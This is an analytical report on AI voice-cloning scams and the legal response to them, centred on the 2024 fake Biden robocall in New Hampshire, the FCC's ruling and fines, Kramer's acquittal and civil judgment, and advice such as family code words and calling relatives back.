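Greek police investigated a gang that they said had used AI to clone the voices of victims' relatives. ENIKOS's *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) reported in September that officers had arrested two men, aged 23 and 25, just after they had taken valuables worth €30,000 from a victim's home. Police tied the gang to thefts of more than €120,000 and estimated its total takings at over €1 million. Arrests can lead investigators to the phones and computers that callers used, and finding cloning software on one of them would be far better proof than a victim's judgment of the voice. But these two men allegedly collected the valuables for the gang, which requires no software. Gang members also posed as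 workers for the electricity network and phone companies, so the €1 million estimate doesn't show how much the gang made by cloning voices.

The largest case of the year targeted companies. In November, US prosecutors unsealed charges accusing three men of impersonating executives and lawyers to steal about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a post on a little-known site, adds that the Justice Department's release refers to imitated "voices or images", calls the technology "super intelligence" and does not name the tools. If that description is accurate, the release does not show how much of the $129 million depended on cloned voices. The prosecutors' evidence may clarify this at trial, but the men had not yet been tried.

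### Secret words and calling back

The Internet Crime Complaint Center's December 2024 notice recommends that families agree on a secret word. This protects them because a criminal can copy a voice from a public video but cannot learn a word from it that the family has never said in public. The method works equally well against a voice clone and a human mimic, and nobody has to judge how the voice sounds.

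A family word works only if people remember it and remember to ask for it. A frightened grandmother may do neither, or may blurt the word out herself. A real grandson who has just been in a car crash may also forget it, and his family could then refuse to help him. The word is also no use against a caller posing as a sheriff's captain. Del Mastro's caller played her a few seconds of crying and ordered her not to speak, so she had little chance to question the voice, though she could still have demanded the word from the man if she had dared.

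The notice also advises people to hang up, look up the number of the bank or organisation that claims to be calling, and ring it directly. People can check on relatives the same way, by calling the number already saved in their phone. This defeats caller ID spoofing as well as cloning, because a criminal who can display the daughter's number still can't answer her phone. Del Mastro discovered the fraud as soon as she called her daughter, but she made that call five hours too late. Schildhorn's real son rang him before he had sent any money.

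Calling the relative back fails if they don't pick up, and scammers often have an explanation ready, such as that the police took the phone. Someone who believes a kidnapper is listening may also be too afraid to hang up. In that case, a second person can call the relative from another phone.

SecureWorld is more pessimistic, writing that voice cloning means calling back a "known" number is no longer reliable. That is true if the number came from the scammer's email. It is hard to see why it would be true of a number the victim already had, unless the criminal has also taken over the phone line.

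Some of the notice's other advice looks weaker. It tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, but the listening studies give little reason to rely on these. It also suggests that people limit recordings of their voices online. Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, told Axios that it was impractical to expect everyone to erase their voice from the internet, and recommended a family code word instead.

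Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, gave Arshad the same recommendation. Her research helps explain why a familiar voice lowers people's guard, which is a good reason for another check, but it did not test secret words. The FBI cites no trial of secret words or of calling back. Calling back is at least supported by cases like Del Mastro's, in which contact with the real relative ended the deception at once. To test secret words properly, researchers would have to find out how many families remember theirs a year later and how many would think to ask for it during a convincing call.

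## Checking the legal response: the fake Biden robocall and the FCC

The fake Biden robocall left far better evidence than most family scam calls. A recording survives, the man behind the call admitted what he had done, and investigators obtained the emails he sent while planning it. The legal response is easier to misread. In 2024 the FCC issued a ruling about AI voices and later a $6 million fine over this call, but the fine did not enforce that ruling.

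### The call

On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The message described Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey" and told people to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting in November.

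The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the preparations from emails, texts, company records and an interview with Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed the script to a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13, and Kramer's father paid him $150. The FCC withheld the magician's name, but Ramer (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, identified him as Paul Carpenter of New Orleans.

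Kramer also needed a number to display, and he wanted a local one because people are more likely to answer those. He found it in the campaign-finance filings of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name. It was the mobile number of the group's treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The FCC redacted her name too, but the League of Women Voters, which later sued Kramer, gives it in a summary of the case. Sullivan was out at dinner when strangers began calling her back. One woman said that President Biden had called her, and she asked to be taken off the list.

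The calls passed through several companies:

1. Kramer gave the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and Sullivan's number to Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of people.
2. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls with equipment belonging to Life Corp., a company under the same ownership.
3. Life handed the calls to phone companies. One of them, Lingo Telecom, put a number of the calls onto the wider phone network.

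By 7:12 pm, about an hour after the calling started, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls, though not all of them were necessarily heard. Kramer had asked for about 25,000, but he told investigators he had sent the message to 5,000 people.

According to Carpenter's sworn statement, Kramer believed nobody could trace a spoofed call. But phone companies still know who handed them each call. An industry group traced the calls to Lingo, Lingo identified Life, and Life identified Voice Broadcasting and Kramer.

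### The link to ElevenLabs

In its order, the FCC states as fact that Carpenter made the recording with ElevenLabs' software, and cites Pindrop and NBC News. Pindrop, a fraud-detection company, analysed the audio and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' text-to-speech engine. NBC News, which had interviewed Carpenter, reported that he used ElevenLabs. Bloomberg had reported in January that ElevenLabs had suspended the account behind the clip.

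The evidence that the robocall was made with ElevenLabs is strong, because Pindrop analysed the audio and a news outlet spoke to Carpenter, who made it. Pindrop had a commercial reason to publicise its finding, but Carpenter had no obvious reason to name the wrong product. The FCC did not cite records from ElevenLabs, which would be stronger evidence because the company says it can trace any clip to a user. The FCC relied on Pindrop's blog post and the news story, so later articles that cite the FCC for the ElevenLabs link add no new evidence.

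The recording would still be a clone even if the attribution were wrong, because Kramer admitted commissioning an imitation of Biden's voice and the White House confirmed that the president had not recorded the message.

### The ruling of 8 February 2024

Congress did not define "artificial or prerecorded voice" when it passed the TCPA in 1991. The FCC ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones, are artificial because "a person is not speaking them", so the Act's consent rule and its exceptions apply to them. For telemarketing, callers need that consent in writing. They must also say at the start who is responsible for the call.

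A clinic can still phone its patients in an AI voice if they have agreed to such calls, so "AI robocalls are now illegal" is too broad. A law firm's analysis, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*, even describes the FCC's ruling as a "compliance roadmap" for companies that want to use AI voices.

The word "now" is misleading too. The FCC was interpreting an existing law, and a federal appeals court had already written in 2023 that an artificial voice could include one "originated by artificial intelligence". The Biden message was also a recording, so the word "prerecorded" would have covered it even if Carpenter had used a human impressionist. The FCC had already fined two conservative activists about $5.1 million under the same Act over election robocalls made in 2020. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story,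 those calls falsely warned people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection.

The FCC encouraged the broader reading in both the headline and the text of its press release. There, the agency said the ruling made "voice cloning technology used in common robocall scams" illegal, as if the commissioners had outlawed the software. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, was more exact in her statement attached to the ruling, writing that such calls are illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent".

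It is also tempting to see the ruling as a response to New Hampshire. The FCC opened its inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, more than two months before the call, and wrote even then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA. Attorneys general from 26 states urged it to confirm this on 16 January 2024, five days before the call. Rosenworcel proposed the ruling about a week after it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) attributes her timing to both the call and the attorneys general, which seems right. The call probably hurried the ruling along, but the FCC was already heading there. (The same law firm wrote that the calls told voters to stay home from the Republican primary. The FCC's order makes clear that the target was the Democratic one.)

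Accounts differ on whether the ruling mentions New Hampshire, possibly because some writers searched only the main text and others searched the whole document. The main text never names the state, though a footnote cites an Associated Press story about the call. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks describes the New Hampshire call in his statement. CommLawBlog's *FCC clarifies that AI generated voices are subject to TCPA* (2024) reports that Rosenworcel cited the call too. She may have done so elsewhere, but her statement in the ruling refers only to calls "designed to confuse us about where and when to vote".

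### The $6 million fine

The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids causing misleading caller ID information to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer broke it by displaying Sullivan's number. The FCC noted that a violation does not depend on what the caller says, so he would have broken the same law by sending the message in his own voice from her number. The FCC would have had no basis for this fine if he had used the clone but displayed his own number.

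The FCC still treated the voice clone as evidence that he meant to deceive voters, and as one reason to increase the penalty.

To set the fine, FCC staff checked a sample of 3,000 calls and confirmed that each had displayed Sullivan's number. The FCC charged its usual $1,000 a call, or $3 million. It then doubled the total to $6 million because Kramer had acted deliberately and egregiously and caused substantial harm. At the resulting rate of $2,000 a call, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19.2 million.

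All five commissioners approved when the FCC (2024) proposed the fine in May, but Nathan Simington is listed as dissenting from the September order that imposed it. The order does not give his reasons, so his dissent is not evidence that he thought the calls were legal. He may have objected to something else, such as the FCC's procedure.

Lingo's offence was giving Kramer's calls the highest rating under STIR/SHAKEN, the system American phone companies use to label each call with how confident they are that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. The rating made other companies less likely to spot the spoofing. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. It also agreed to check more carefully who its customers are and who is passing calls to it, and to follow strict rules for verifying caller ID. These duties may do more than Kramer's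 fine to prevent similar calls, because they apply whether a call uses a cloned voice, an impressionist or an ordinary recording.

### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer separately. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that he faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22.

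Kramer did not deny arranging the calls. He testified that he wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI, and that the calls were to be his "one good deed this year", according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He also argued that the state's voter-suppression law did not apply, because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Biden did not campaign there or put his name on the ballot. However, the party eventually seated the state's delegates at its convention, so "meaningless" is an exaggeration.

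Some evidence supports Kramer's wake-up-call defence. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and knew she "would blow it up". Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

Kramer's behaviour afterwards fits the defence less well. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". Carpenter said Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer kept quiet for a month and took responsibility only three days after Carpenter told his story to NBC. He later claimed that the rules would never have changed without him, but the FCC had opened its inquiry two months before he sent the calls. Even a sincere warning could have kept some people who believed the message from voting.

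The jury did not have to explain its verdict, so nobody can tell which of his arguments persuaded it. The acquittal means that the state failed to prove these particular crimes beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not establish that the calls were lawful.

### The civil judgment

The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the companies in March 2024. Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting settled in 2025 and agreed to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls. Kramer never responded to the suit, so a federal judge entered a default judgment against him on 21 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

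The reasoning and the sums come from a magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of two state election laws. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the resulting $2,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, which would give each of the three voters $7,500, or $22,500 in total. The TCPA, which the FCC's ruling interprets, accounts for only $4,500 of that total.

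The acquittal did not prevent any of this. The voters sued under different laws, and in a civil case they needed to show only that their claims were more likely true than not. They also did not need to show that the call had worked. All three had realised it was fake and had voted.

The court also banned Kramer, though not other consultants, from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. The League of Women Voters says the ban covers deceptive robocalls that intimidate voters in any US election and AI-generated political robocalls that misrepresent their source.

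The judgment sets a weaker precedent than the "critical precedent" the League called it. Kramer didn't show up, so nobody argued his side and the court took the complaint's factual claims as true. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which American courts disagree. An earlier ruling in the case may help future plaintiffs more. In March 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Free Speech For People, the court refused to dismiss the claims after two of the companies contested them. It held that a call like this could count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

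The Center Square reported that Kramer "will pay more fines". The new sum was damages for three voters, not a fine, and Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay it. He had also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, and the plaintiffs said they would consider further action, but as of November 2025 Kramer had shown no sign of paying.

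### The law since then

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules specifically for AI calls, including a requirement to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call. The Associated Press reported that the agency showed signs of moving towards looser regulation after Donald Trump won that year's election.

The 2024 ruling has also carried less weight in court since June 2025, when the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA in private lawsuits. A judge could now decide that an AI voice is not "artificial", though that seems unlikely given the word's plain meaning.

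In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI or recorded voices on calls to mobile phones without consent. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about "package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments", for which the FCC already makes allowances. In a National Consumer Law Center statement, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes imitating recognisable voices. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

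The FCC asked for public comments and could have ruled before the November midterms. But Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), a post on a little-known site, reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the FCC had "zero plans" to act. The consent rule still stood on 28 October. Even if the FCC had agreed, a repeat of Kramer's call would still have been illegal under the laws against malicious spoofing and voter intimidation.

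### Did the call keep anyone from voting?

Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate by a margin several times larger than the number of calls, so Kramer could not have changed the result even if every call had kept a Biden supporter at home.

Some people may still have stayed home. The FCC did not identify any who did, and the law did not require it to. We can learn little about other recipients from the three plaintiffs, because people who saw through the call were probably more likely to sue than people who never found out it was fake. The woman who told Sullivan that Biden had phoned her may have believed the call was real. A researcher with Kramer's list could compare turnout among the voters he called with turnout among similar voters he didn't call, which would be much better evidence than anecdotes from either side.

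Officials and voting-rights groups mostly base their case on the attempt and on other kinds of harm. Sullivan spent that evening and all of the next day correcting the message, and the League diverted staff and money to reassuring voters. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, warned that such recordings could have "devastating effects on the democratic election process", but this call is weak evidence for that claim.

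Some researchers doubt that AI makes much difference to election deception. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 election deepfakes in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Kramer's call fits that argument fairly well. A competent impressionist could have read his script, and the list of Democratic voters and Sullivan's number would have been just as useful. The software let a magician make Kramer a passable imitation of Biden in 76 minutes for $150, without having to do the voice himself.
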